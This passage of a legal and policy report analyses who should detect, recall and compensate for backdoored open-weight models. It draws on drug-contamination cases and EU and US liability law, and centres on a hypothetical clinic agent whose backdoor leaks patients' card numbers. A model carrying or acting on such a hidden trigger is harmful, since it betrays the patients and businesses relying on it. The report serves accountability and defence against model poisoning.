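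Volunteers therefore supply a large part of what people run, but these figures do not show how large, because some developers publish their own GGUF files and the figures count files rather than users. The clinic company might never use a volunteer's copy, because companies normally fine-tune from the full-precision weights. A small business that runs a ready-made model on its own computers is more likely to depend on a volunteer's copy.

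### How Hugging Face and LM Studio answered a warning

Fogel and colleagues showed that a repackaged file can carry hidden instructions even when its weights are unchanged. They uploaded test files to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. They then removed the files.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025. The company asked for more details and concluded a week after the report that the problem was how the site displays part of the file, not a vulnerability in its system. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. On June 20, the researchers contacted LM Studio, which makes a program for downloading and running models. LM Studio replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

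Repackagers and hosting sites have a reasonable case against being held responsible. Neither wrote the hidden instructions, and a site with millions of files cannot have an expert read each one. Many repackagers change the text that accompanies a model for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, so a scanner that flagged every difference from the original would raise too many false alarms. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked could also disguise the instructions. Users know what the model will connect to, which affects how much scrutiny it needs. A copy that suggests recipes needs less than one that handles payments. American law protects websites from many claims over material their users post, though no court is known to have decided whether this covers a backdoored model.

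On the other hand, Fogel and colleagues point out that downloaders treat high download counts as a sign that a file is safe. A clean scan on the same page probably adds to that impression, and few users could judge the file's contents themselves. Screening by the hosting site would have the same cost advantage as screening by the developer. Fogel and colleagues believe a scanner that looked for a combination of a few suspicious features would have caught their own files.

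LM Studio's answer is fair to a company like the clinic agent's fine-tuner, which can compare a copy with the original before building on it, but it doesn't protect the patients, who never downloaded anything. By the reasoning in *Dotterweich*, the burden should fall on everyone who had an opportunity to find out, which could include the hosting site as well as the fine-tuner. Hugging Face and LM Studio would also find it harder to argue in a future negligence case that nobody could have foreseen this danger. The report they received in 2025 might count as a warning, as the FDA's letter to Park did.

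### What hosting sites scan and sign

The Hugging Face scans that Fogel and colleagues encountered check for known malware, weaknesses in model formats and software, and files that could run harmful code when loaded. These checks are valuable and might have caught the fake OpenAI repository that HiddenLayer found, but none of them tests whether the model behaves differently when a trigger appears. A clean result means the file is unlikely to harm the computer that opens it, and a user could easily mistake that result for a finding that the model is safe.

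Signing is even less developed. According to Fogel and colleagues, repackagers distribute GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they made them. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes cryptographically, but a repackager's signature shows only who uploaded a file, not whether it matches the developer's release. Other software has better tools for this. The SLSA framework, for example, sets standards for signed records that link a finished program to the process that built it.

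Downloaders can partly make up for the missing signatures by comparing the text that accompanies a copied model with the developer's own version. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this, but it cannot determine whether a difference is malicious, and it needs a trustworthy original to compare against.

### Confirming the danger and stopping the harm

The FDA's rules define a recall as the removal or correction of a product that breaks the law. The company responsible for the product normally carries out the recall, while the FDA classifies the danger. Class I, the most serious, means a reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health. FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* advises manufacturers and distributors to prepare their recall procedures in advance. There appears to be no official procedure for withdrawing an open-weight model,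 but the steps of a drug recall adapt fairly well.

Baxter first recalled heparin on January 17, 2008, two months before the FDA identified the contaminant. A strong link between the product and the reactions was enough to justify the recall, and waiting for the cause would have exposed more patients. In the clinic case, if investigators could reproduce the theft, that would justify stopping the agent immediately, even if it took months to learn who planted the backdoor.

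Baxter left most of its heparin on the market until February 29, partly because the FDA feared a shortage if half the country's supply disappeared at once. DoorDash's estimate that replacing a model would take six months suggests that companies that depend on one have a similar problem. But a fine-tuner, unlike Baxter, can cut off the dangerous function and keep the rest. If the clinic agent had no other way to leak private data, the fine-tuner could disconnect it from the payment system within minutes and let it keep booking appointments while engineers prepared a replacement.

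A base model would be difficult to place in a single recall class, because the same backdoor might be a nuisance in a recipe app and a disaster in a hospital. The class would have to depend on the product that uses the model.

### Warning users and removing the files

A drug company's recall plan must specify whether the public needs a warning. Under the recall rules reproduced by FindLaw, the warning can go out through the general news media or to particular groups, such as doctors and hospitals. A warning about a model should reach the people who run it and include the model's name, the hashes of all known bad copies, what the backdoor does, and which tools to disconnect.

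The warning should not include the trigger, because anyone who learned it could attack products that still use the model. The rest of the warning should go out without waiting for a fix, even though software teams often keep a flaw secret until they have one. A backdoored model may never get a reliable fix, and its users can protect themselves at once by limiting what it can access.

The hosting site should then block downloads and look for other copies. Matching hashes will find exact duplicates, including those on other sites that cooperate, but not altered copies. The site should also keep a sealed copy of the file and its upload records as evidence.

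A pharmacist can send a recalled vial back, but blocking downloads does nothing about the copies that companies already have.

### Finding everyone who received the model

A drug recall notice goes to "consignees", which the FDA defines as anyone who received, bought or used the product. Finding them is easier than it was in 2008, because the Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires a serial number on each package of most prescription drugs and requires sellers to pass records to the next buyer. A company that identifies a fake or dangerously contaminated product has 24 hours to notify the FDA and any trading partners that may have received it. This system might have shown whose heparin Robert Allen received, but it would not have led investigators to the Chinese workshops, because the law covers finished drugs and not their ingredients.

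Model supply chains have no equivalent. A hosting site can start with the models whose uploaders named the withdrawn model as their base, but most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Lineage tests could find some of the others. A match would justify contacting the uploader, but not deleting the model without further checks. Neither method would find fine-tuned versions that companies never published.

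Developers could keep a list of recipients by requiring contact details before each download, which Hugging Face already allows. However, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act treats free software as a commercial product if users must hand over personal data, unless the data is used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A list used only for security warnings should qualify for this exception, but it would still miss anyone who got the model from a repackager.

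### Checking that the withdrawal worked

The FDA expects a company to send status reports during a recall, usually every two to four weeks. According to the eCFR, the reports should include how many recipients the company has notified, how many replied, how much stock they had, and how much they returned or corrected. The company also checks that recipients got the notice and acted on it.

The fine-tuner could meet this standard for the clinic agent because it knows all 200 clinics. If 194 confirmed that they had replaced the model, it could call the other six. The developer or hosting site would find this much harder for the base model. If 40,000 people had downloaded it and the site could contact only 900, it would not know what the other 39,100 had done, even if all 900 replied.

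A legal duty to withdraw a model therefore cannot sensibly require anyone to eliminate every copy. It could require the developer and hosting site to act quickly, contact everyone they can identify, and publish how many recipients they failed to reach, so that regulators can judge how much danger remains.

### Who must report under the Cyber Resilience Act

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have had to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a weakness that a malicious actor has reliably been shown to have used. The other is an incident with a severe effect on the security of a product. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

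| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the full notification |

If a fine-tuner learned of the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday, its early warning would be due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It would file both through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both go to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally shares them with the teams in other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, confirms that the reporting duty covers products already on the market.

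A backdoor that a researcher finds before anyone has used it would not count as actively exploited. The manufacturer would have to report it only if it amounted to a severe incident.

Whether a company must report depends on its role and how it makes money. The table applies the Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, to the chain behind the clinic agent. It assumes that regulators would treat a file of weights as software, which is uncertain.

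| Party | Duty to report |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuner whose software the clinics install | Yes |
| Fine-tuner that runs the agent only on its own servers | Usually no |
| Developer that charges for the model | Yes |
| Developer that gives the model away to earn money from other products | Possibly |
| Organisation that qualifies as a "steward" of free, open-source software | From December 11, 2027 |
| Volunteer who repackages models for free | No |
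| Hosting site | Not merely for hosting |

The entry for hosting sites comes from Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software* (2026). Under the Act, storing software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market. A site that sold its own products would have the same duties for them as any other manufacturer.

The parties best placed to warn other users may therefore have no duty to report. A volunteer who found that a popular copy was backdoored could not use the official platform, because ENISA has not yet opened it to voluntary reports. The Act's fines also appear to apply only from December 11, 2027, according to the legal technology publication ComplexDiscovery, so a manufacturer that missed the 24-hour deadline before then might face no fine under the Act.

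## Choosing who compensates the people harmed

If nobody catches the thief who stole from the clinics' patients, the patients will bear the $10 million loss unless the law makes someone else pay. The payer could be the fine-tuner, the base model's developer, every company in the chain jointly, or a fund that many companies pay into.

When deciding who should pay, American judges have considered who can prevent the harm, who can afford to compensate for it, and who is easy to sue. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can guard against hazards that the public cannot, insure against the remaining losses, and spread the cost among its customers. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court let an injured driver sue a car dealer, partly because the dealer may be the only company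 in the supply chain that a victim can sue.

### Making the fine-tuner pay

The fine-tuner could not inspect the developer's data, but it decided that the agent would handle card numbers. If it has to pay for any theft, it has a reason to limit what the agent can reach, even when no test would find a backdoor. It is also easy to sue, because it has a contract with the clinics and does business where they are. It can pass on the cost by charging more for the agent. An extra $500 a year from each of the 200 clinics would raise $100,000 a year for insurance.

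However, a small software company may have far less than $10 million, and insurers may not want the risk. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open legal question, and argue that it could deter companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for small companies but keep them liable, which helps the patients only if the company can pay.

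Strict liability can also seem unfair to a fine-tuner that took every sensible precaution. The usual answer is that the fine-tuner can recover what it paid from whoever supplied the backdoor, but this is unlikely to work if the supplier is an anonymous uploader.

The patients might sue their clinic instead, since it is the business they know. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A clinic that blamed its agent would probably lose too. But a clinic is even less likely than the fine-tuner to find a backdoor, so making it pay would do less to prevent the next backdoor.

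### Making the developer pay

The developer is the natural choice to pay compensation if it planted the backdoor or let one in through poor controls. It chose the training data, and improving its controls protects every product built on the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that a base model's provider generally should not be responsible for risks that arise only from how a customer applies the model, unless the provider failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. An inherited backdoor is not such a risk, because it was in the model before the customer used it.

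A large technology company could easily pay $10 million in compensation, but a student developer could not. A developer that gives its model away has no price to raise, so it cannot spread the cost among its users as Traynor envisaged. Even a large company might be unable to pay if many products built on its model failed at once.

Suing the developer may be difficult even if the patients know who it is. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear an injured worker's claim against a British machine maker that had not directed its business at the state. A foreign developer that posts a model for anyone to download could make a similar argument. The patients would have a better answer to it if the developer had also sold services to local customers.

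### Making everyone pay jointly

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Suppose patients lose $10 million, a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the fine-tuner 30%, and the developer has disappeared. The patients can claim all $10 million from the fine-tuner, whereas they would recover at most $3 million if each company owed only its own share.

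This rule makes suing much easier, because the patients need to reach only one solvent company. It also gives a fine-tuner a reason to choose a developer that is identifiable and able to pay, since it may otherwise have to cover the developer's share.

Many American states have limited joint liability because it can make a company with a small share of the fault pay everyone else's share. A hosting site with plenty of money could become the main target even if a court thought it only 5% responsible. Joint liability also can't recover more than the reachable defendants have. If the fine-tuner has $4 million and everyone else is out of reach, the patients are still left $6 million short.

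### Paying from a common fund

A common fund could pay patients without waiting for anyone to find out where the backdoor came from. It would help most when every party was careful or the responsible one has vanished, which are the cases private liability handles worst. It could also pay when the fine-tuner is bankrupt, if enough companies had contributed.

A fund does less to prevent harm, because a careless company and a careful one might pay the same amount. Charging riskier companies more would help, but nobody can yet measure a model's chance of containing a backdoor well enough to set an accurate price. The fund's designers would also have to decide who contributes. A levy on commercial sales would fall on fine-tuners and exempt most developers of free models, even though their models introduced the risk.

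A fund works best if it pays only after claims against the companies have failed. If it paid first and never sought repayment, it would protect a developer that had planted a backdoor deliberately.

### Who was sued over contaminated valsartan

Valsartan is a widely used drug for high blood pressure. In the summer of 2018, regulators in the United States, Europe and Canada found that some generic versions contained nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that includes probable human carcinogens. Judge Robert Kugler (2021) wrote in *MTD Opinion 5* that some makers of the active ingredient had changed their manufacturing process, particularly the solvents, as early as 2012. Contaminated ingredient may therefore have been in much of the American supply for about six years. The FDA allowed 96 nanograms a day of one nitrosamine, NDMA, and its tests found levels about 160 times as high.

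Unlike the heparin contamination, this was apparently an accident, and the ingredient makers caused it themselves. It is therefore more like a flaw a developer introduces through its own training process than an outsider's attack.

The plaintiffs sued about 40 companies, at every stage. They included patients with cancer, healthy people who wanted medical monitoring, buyers seeking refunds, and insurers that had paid for prescriptions. In 2020, Kugler rejected the companies' argument that federal drug law barred the claims (*MTD Order 1*). Later rulings treated the makers and the sellers very differently.

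| Defendants | Examples | Early rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient and pill makers | Zhejiang Huahai, Hetero, Teva, Torrent | Claims for negligence, fraud and breach of express warranty survived |
| Wholesalers | Cardinal Health, McKesson | Negligence and express warranty claims failed as first written |
| Pharmacies | Walgreens, CVS, Walmart | Negligence and express warranty claims failed as first written, as did strict liability claims in 29 jurisdictions |

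The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey issued the warranty rulings in *MTD Order 3* and the fraud ruling in *MTD Order 4*. An express warranty is a specific promise about a product. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had promised a drug equivalent to the approved original.

Kugler dismissed the negligence claims because the plaintiffs had lumped the defendants together without explaining what duty each owed and how each had breached it. He let the plaintiffs ask to try again, and he did not decide that wholesalers and pharmacies owed patients no duty. Patients who sued a repackager, a hosting site and a clinic in one complaint could make the same mistake if they didn't separate the allegations against each.

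The strict liability rulings show that a patient's claim can depend on where the patient lives. Kugler dismissed these claims against pharmacies under the law of 28 states and the District of Columbia, but let them continue under the law of more than 20 other jurisdictions. Iowa appears on both lists. Courts that protect pharmacies often reason that pharmacies provide a professional service and do not simply sell goods. A clinic could argue the same about its use of a booking agent.

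The plaintiffs also had to connect the companies to purchases. The court's *Special Master Report on Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Amend Master Complaints* (2021) explains that, for each defendant in a class action, at least one named plaintiff must allege an injury traceable to that defendant. Alleging that a defendant was a subsidiary of a company that had sold the drug was not enough. Product codes on the packages helped plaintiffs identify the sellers, much as a record of model hashes could help the clinics' patients.

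In the clinic case, a patient whose card number leaked but who has not yet suffered fraud is in much the same position as the plaintiffs who sought monitoring. Kugler dismissed independent claims for monitoring under the law of 17 states, although in 16 of them plaintiffs might still recover the cost as part of another claim. If the patient wanted the fine-tuner to pay for credit monitoring, the outcome could also vary by state.

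### Why buyers were not entitled to a full refund

People who had bought valsartan without falling ill initially claimed losses on the grounds that the pills were worthless, that the pills were worth less than the price paid, or that the buyers had spent money on replacement drugs. The court rejected the reduced-value theory because the plaintiffs had given no basis for calculating the reduction, and the plaintiffs did not pursue it further. In a trial involving insurers, the main question became whether the drug had been worth anything.

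The insurers' economist, Rena Conti, said the contaminated drugs had no economic value because they were illegal to sell and so had no legitimate supply. Judge Renée Bumb, who took over the case in 2024, excluded this opinion in April 2025. She also found that the insurers were not entitled to a full refund as a matter of law (Mealey's, *Valsartan MDL Judge Says Full Refund Not Required, Expert On Damages Excluded*, 2025).

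Patients had already taken the drug, and it had lowered their blood pressure. According to Eric Alexander, who writes for a blog by drug-company defense lawyers, Bumb held that the insurers could still try to prove that contamination made the drug valueless. But she wrote that "causation must be front and center," so they would need evidence about cancer, not just evidence that the sale was unlawful.

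Clinics that wanted their money back from the fine-tuner might face the same difficulty. The backdoor would not automatically make an agent worthless if it had booked appointments correctly for months before the theft. The clinics would have a stronger case if they could show that no informed buyer would have accepted the agent at any price.

### The dismissal of the first injury case

The first injury case chosen for trial concerned a man who began taking valsartan in about September 2016. Doctors diagnosed him with liver cancer in August 2018, and he died in March 2020. His lawyers relied on a single expert to show that the contaminated drug had caused his cancer. In November 2025, Judge Bumb excluded the expert's opinion and dismissed the case permanently. *Valsartan MDL Judge Excludes Causation Expert, Dismisses 1st Bellwether Case* (Mealey's, 2025) quotes her calling part of the testimony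 "nothing more than speculative ipse dixit", an unsupported assertion.

The man already had cirrhosis, the strongest risk factor for his type of cancer, and also had obesity and diabetes. O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026) describes how the expert dismissed these explanations. She said he would not have developed cancer until about April 2023 without the drug, but she based this partly on a study of hepatitis C patients that Bumb considered irrelevant. Bumb also found that she had not properly assessed each of his other conditions.

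The expert could not say how much NDMA from valsartan would cause this cancer. Two studies of people who took the drug had found a statistically significant increase in liver cancer, but the increase was small. Alexander (2025) calculates from these studies that about 14% and 11% of the liver cancers among people who took the drug were attributable to it. The calculation uses the relative risk, which is the rate of cancer among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people:

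share of cases caused by exposure = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Alexander's percentages correspond to relative risks of about 1.16 and 1.12. If 100 people would have developed the cancer anyway and exposure raised the number to 116, the drug would account for 16 of the 116 cases, or about 14%. A relative risk above 2 would make the drug the more likely cause of an average patient's cancer. Evidence about a particular patient can change that probability, so this calculation is only a guide.

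The dismissal also ended the claims against the remaining distributors. Without proof that the contamination had caused the cancer, the court did not need to decide which company should pay. But the court did not decide whether contaminated valsartan can cause cancer in general, and plaintiffs had filed more than 1,000 cases. The clinics' patients could probably prove causation more easily if the agent's logs survived.

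### What the settlements paid for

Several manufacturers settled claims for financial losses without admitting wrongdoing. Hetero, which made both the ingredient and finished pills, agreed to pay about $11.37 million. Sartan Medication Settlement's *Economic Loss Short Form* (2026) says that consumers as a group can receive at most 40% of the fund after deductions, and that each consumer will generally get at most $40 for each 30-day supply.

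The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026) limits the Hetero settlement to people and insurers that paid for the drug between May and July 2018. It expressly excludes claims for injury and medical monitoring. The judge scheduled a final hearing for June 30, 2026.

Mealey's *Plaintiffs File Motion For Economic Loss Settlement With Party In Valsartan MDL* (2025) reports a separate $2 million agreement in the same litigation. A maker of losartan, a related drug, agreed to pay $1.899 million, according to Law360's *Drug Manufacturer Agrees To $1.89M Settlement To End Claims In Losartan MDL* (2025). Sartan Medication Settlement's *Case Information* shows that the manufacturer Vivimed's settlement also covers pills sold by its repackager. A fine-tuner or developer could similarly settle on behalf of a group of companies, so the patients wouldn't have to sue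 each one.

### How the new EU rules treat software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. It treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The old rules, from 1985, did not mention software. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that an explanatory passage treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

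Suppose the clinic agent's backdoor made it cancel urgent appointments, and a patient whose infection went untreated lost a kidney. The patient could claim compensation from the fine-tuner as the agent's manufacturer. If the base model was a defective component that made the agent defective, she could also claim from the base model's developer. The Directive covers intangible components but does not mention model weights. Weights control what the agent does in much the same way as ordinary software, but the developer might argue that they are only information, which the Directive excludes.

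If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the whole loss from either. Neither can reduce what it owes her by pointing to a criminal who contributed to the harm or to a disclaimer in a contract or licence.

Hacker and Holweg want a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count automatically as a new manufacturer under the Directive, and vice versa. This would make the rules more consistent, but it would matter little to the fine-tuner here, because a company that sells an agent under its own name is already the agent's manufacturer, even if it barely changed the base model.

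### When a court can presume a defect

The patient must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the patient has presented a plausible claim.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
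- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the harm.

Cancelling urgent appointments for no reason might qualify as an obvious malfunction. Even if it did not, the court could presume that the agent was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove and the patient showed that it was at least likely. She would not have to explain how the model worked. The company could still rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

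These rules would have helped the valsartan plaintiffs less than they might seem to. A court can presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect, but if a man with liver cancer also has cirrhosis, the cirrhosis is an obvious alternative cause.

### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same defence in the old rules depended on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on usual industry practice. SPL's argument that nobody in the heparin industry used the necessary tests would therefore probably have failed in Europe, because scientists already had them.

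For a backdoor, the defence would depend on whether any published method could have found it. If an expert ran Microsoft's scanner on the original model and found the trigger, the fine-tuner could not avoid liability by showing that few companies used such scanners. Its defence would be stronger if the backdoor was dormant and no known test could reveal it. EU countries can keep existing laws that exclude this defence and, under certain conditions, add new exclusions, so the outcome may vary by country.

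The developer of a model with a dormant backdoor might instead argue that the defect did not exist at release. This raises the same question as the American component rule, and no court is known to have answered it.

### Who pays when the model is free

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects volunteers and researchers, but not a company that builds their software into a commercial product. The result for the patient who lost a kidney would therefore depend on where the base model came from.

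| Source of the base model | Claim against the source | Claim against the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Company that charges for the model | Yes | Yes |
| Company that gives it away to promote paid services | Possibly | Yes |
| University that releases it without commercial purpose | No | Yes |
| Volunteer who repackages it for free | No | Yes |

The fine-tuner is therefore often the only company left to pay. This is defensible because the fine-tuner earns money from the product and can decide whether to trust a free component. It also gives the fine-tuner a financial reason to prefer a developer that accepts liability. But the exemption covers even careless developers, so a university that ignored clear evidence of poisoned data would escape this claim. The patient could still sue the university under national negligence law.

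A company that gives a model away for business reasons is the hardest to classify. Under the Directive, a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. A developer that collected users' personal data in exchange for the model would generally be acting commercially, unless it used the data only to improve security or compatibility, which is the same exception as under the Cyber Resilience Act. A developer that collected nothing could argue that the release was not commercial, while the patient would argue that it was meant to attract customers. The licence also matters, since some models with public weights have restrictions that may disqualify them as open source.

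If the fine-tuner is outside the EU, the patient can claim from its importer or authorised representative. If the fine-tuner is bankrupt and nobody else is liable, the Directive allows but does not require countries to compensate her through a fund, preferably without using public money.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries must incorporate the Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market from that day onwards. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the original text set the start one day later and was then corrected. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording. A clinic agent placed on the market before the start date would generally remain under the old rules, where the status of software is less certain.

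Many countries were late to prepare. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft laws. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found national differences emerging. According to *PLD Implementation Tracker*, Germany's government adopted a draft in December 2025 that follows the Directive closely, while France's government has yet to answer a parliamentary question about when it would present a bill. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) tracks the national laws that followed.

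A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on that country's existing law, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### Whether American law treats software as a product

American product liability law developed around physical objects. The 1998 *Restatement* defines a product as tangible personal property, but allows courts to include other things distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have often distinguished a product's working parts from the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for a mushroom guide after two readers became seriously ill, reasoning that the information in a book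 was not a product. The court suggested that software that failed to work as designed might be different.

The most relevant AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, talked with chatbots on Character.AI for months and then killed himself. Federal judge Anne Conway in Florida treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

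Garcia also sued Google, alleging that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and that the company had contributed to the app. Conway let her pursue a claim against Google as a component supplier because her allegations supported an inference that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Google denied responsibility for the app.

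The ruling gives limited help to patients who want to sue a base model's developer. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Google was also allegedly much more involved than a developer is when a stranger downloads its model. The clinic's patients would probably have to use the other branch of the component rule and show that the model was already defective.

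The patients should have less trouble with the distinction between design and ideas, because a backdoor that sends card numbers to a thief is a malfunction, and they would not be complaining about any opinion the agent expressed.

### Why stolen card details may fall outside product liability

Even if the agent is a product, the patients lost money rather than suffered an injury. Under the *Restatement*, product liability covers financial loss when it results from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product. A patient who lost a kidney could therefore claim her lost wages, but one who lost only $500 to card fraud usually could not recover it through product liability.

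This limit, known as the economic loss rule, has two main justifications. Companies that deal with each other can divide financial risks by contract, and without the rule one mistake could produce claims from an almost unlimited number of people. These reasons are persuasive when a clinic sues the fine-tuner over lost income, but much weaker when a patient sues over a stolen card number. The patient never had a chance to negotiate, and it may be possible to tell from the logs exactly whose details the agent leaked.

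Some courts allow exceptions, as Pennsylvania's did for the hospital employees after thieves stole their data. Others have applied the limit strictly. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover fraud losses through negligence claims against a supermarket chain after hackers breached its payment system.

Banks may bear much of the loss. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so many patients would get most of their money back without suing anyone. The banks would then look for someone to reimburse them.

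The EU Directive reaches a similar result by listing the damage it covers. This includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. An explanatory passage excludes purely financial loss and privacy violations. Copying a card number neither destroys nor corrupts it, so the theft alone would not support a claim.

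| Effect of the backdoor | EU product liability | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patient loses money to card fraud | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Patient loses a kidney after a cancelled appointment | Covered | Covered if the agent is a product |
| Agent erases a patient's personal files | Covered | Uncertain |
| Clinic loses income | Not covered | Usually a matter for its contract |

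European patients have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows compensation for both financial loss and distress when a company breaches its rules. The clinic decides why it collects the patients' data and the fine-tuner handles the data for it, so both must keep the data secure. If both are responsible, a patient can claim the full amount from either. A company can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible in any way. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation hit by a cyberattack must prove that its security was appropriate.

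The base model's developer would probably not be liable under the GDPR for the theft if it neither received the patients' data nor decided how the clinics would use it. It could not make that argument if it had planted the backdoor to collect the card numbers.

American patients would depend more on contracts, state privacy laws and the exceptions to the economic loss rule. The clinics could sue the fine-tuner for breaking its contract, but software contracts often cap damages at the fees the customer has paid. If each clinic had paid $6,000, the cap would cover only 12% of its patients' average loss of $50,000.

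The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove some of these obstacles. It would classify AI systems as products, let injured people sue the developers in federal court, and make a company that substantially modifies a system liable as a developer. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover the stolen money. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive legal papers, though this would not help against an anonymous uploader. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

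## Dividing the loss among the companies in the chain

A company that compensates the patients may be able to recover some or all of the money from other companies in the chain. If the clinic agent's fine-tuner has paid the full $10 million, the amount it gets back depends on what the other companies did, what they promised, and whether they can pay.

### How a company recovers what it has paid

Contribution lets one liable company make another pay its share of the loss, usually in proportion to fault. If the fine-tuner has paid patients $10 million and a court finds a repackager 5% responsible, the fine-tuner can claim $500,000 from it. But American courts generally allow this only if the repackager was also liable to the patients. Where the law bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, a developer or repackager may not be liable to patients for stolen card details, and it would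 then owe the fine-tuner no contribution.

Indemnity transfers the whole loss. Courts sometimes order it without a contract when a seller is liable only because it passed on somebody else's defective product. FindLaw's *The Expanding Indemnity Rights of Non-Manufacturing Product Sellers* explains that strict liability exposed wholesalers and retailers to claims over products they had no part in making. A Texas statute generally requires manufacturers to indemnify such sellers unless the seller's own misconduct caused the loss. Cases are harder when both companies were at fault. If the fine-tuner gave its agent access to card numbers the agent did not need, a court would probably refuse full indemnity and leave the fine-tuner to claim contribution.

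A supplier can also promise indemnity in writing, as Stearns (2008) describes for food companies in *Indemnification, Contribution, and Allocation of Fault*. Crowell & Moring (2021), a law firm writing about medical devices, distinguishes a duty to indemnify, which usually covers the final judgment or settlement, from a duty to defend, under which the supplier takes over the defence. A fine-tuner whose contract includes only a duty to indemnify might have to fund years of litigation before it received anything.

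A buyer can sue for breach of warranty if goods fall short of what the seller promised. American sales law adds some promises automatically, including that goods sold by a merchant are fit for ordinary use. But a free download is probably not a sale, and the developer's licence usually disclaims these promises anyway.

### What an "as is" licence disclaims

Developers release many open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, two standard licences for free software. Under both, the software comes "as is", without warranties. The MIT licence also excludes the software authors' liability for any damages, whether the claim is in contract, negligence or anything else. Apache 2.0 makes the recipient "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the work. It also limits liability except where the law requires otherwise, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts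 as examples.

These terms work best against the fine-tuner, which accepted them when it used the model. If an accidental backdoor forced the fine-tuner to withdraw its agent, costing it $2 million in sales, it probably could not recover that money from the developer. A developer that planted the backdoor would get much less protection, because courts generally do not let anyone use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud.

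The licence does not bind the patients, because they never agreed to it. The Apache wording is consistent with this, since it limits only what contributors owe "to You", the recipient. The MIT licence is worded more broadly, but that cannot take away a stranger's rights. American product liability law goes further for bodily injury. Under the *Restatement*, a disclaimer does not defeat a claim over a new product even if the injured person bought it and accepted the terms.

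It is less clear whether the licence stops the fine-tuner from claiming contribution after it has paid the patients. The developer could argue that contribution is a form of damages, which the fine-tuner agreed not to claim. The fine-tuner could reply that it is enforcing the developer's share of a debt to the patients, which the licence never removed. The fine-tuner's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question for an open-weight model.

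Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product cannot seek reimbursement from that company if it waived that right by contract. A developer might argue that a standard open-source licence contains such a waiver, though neither Apache 2.0 nor MIT mentions reimbursement explicitly.

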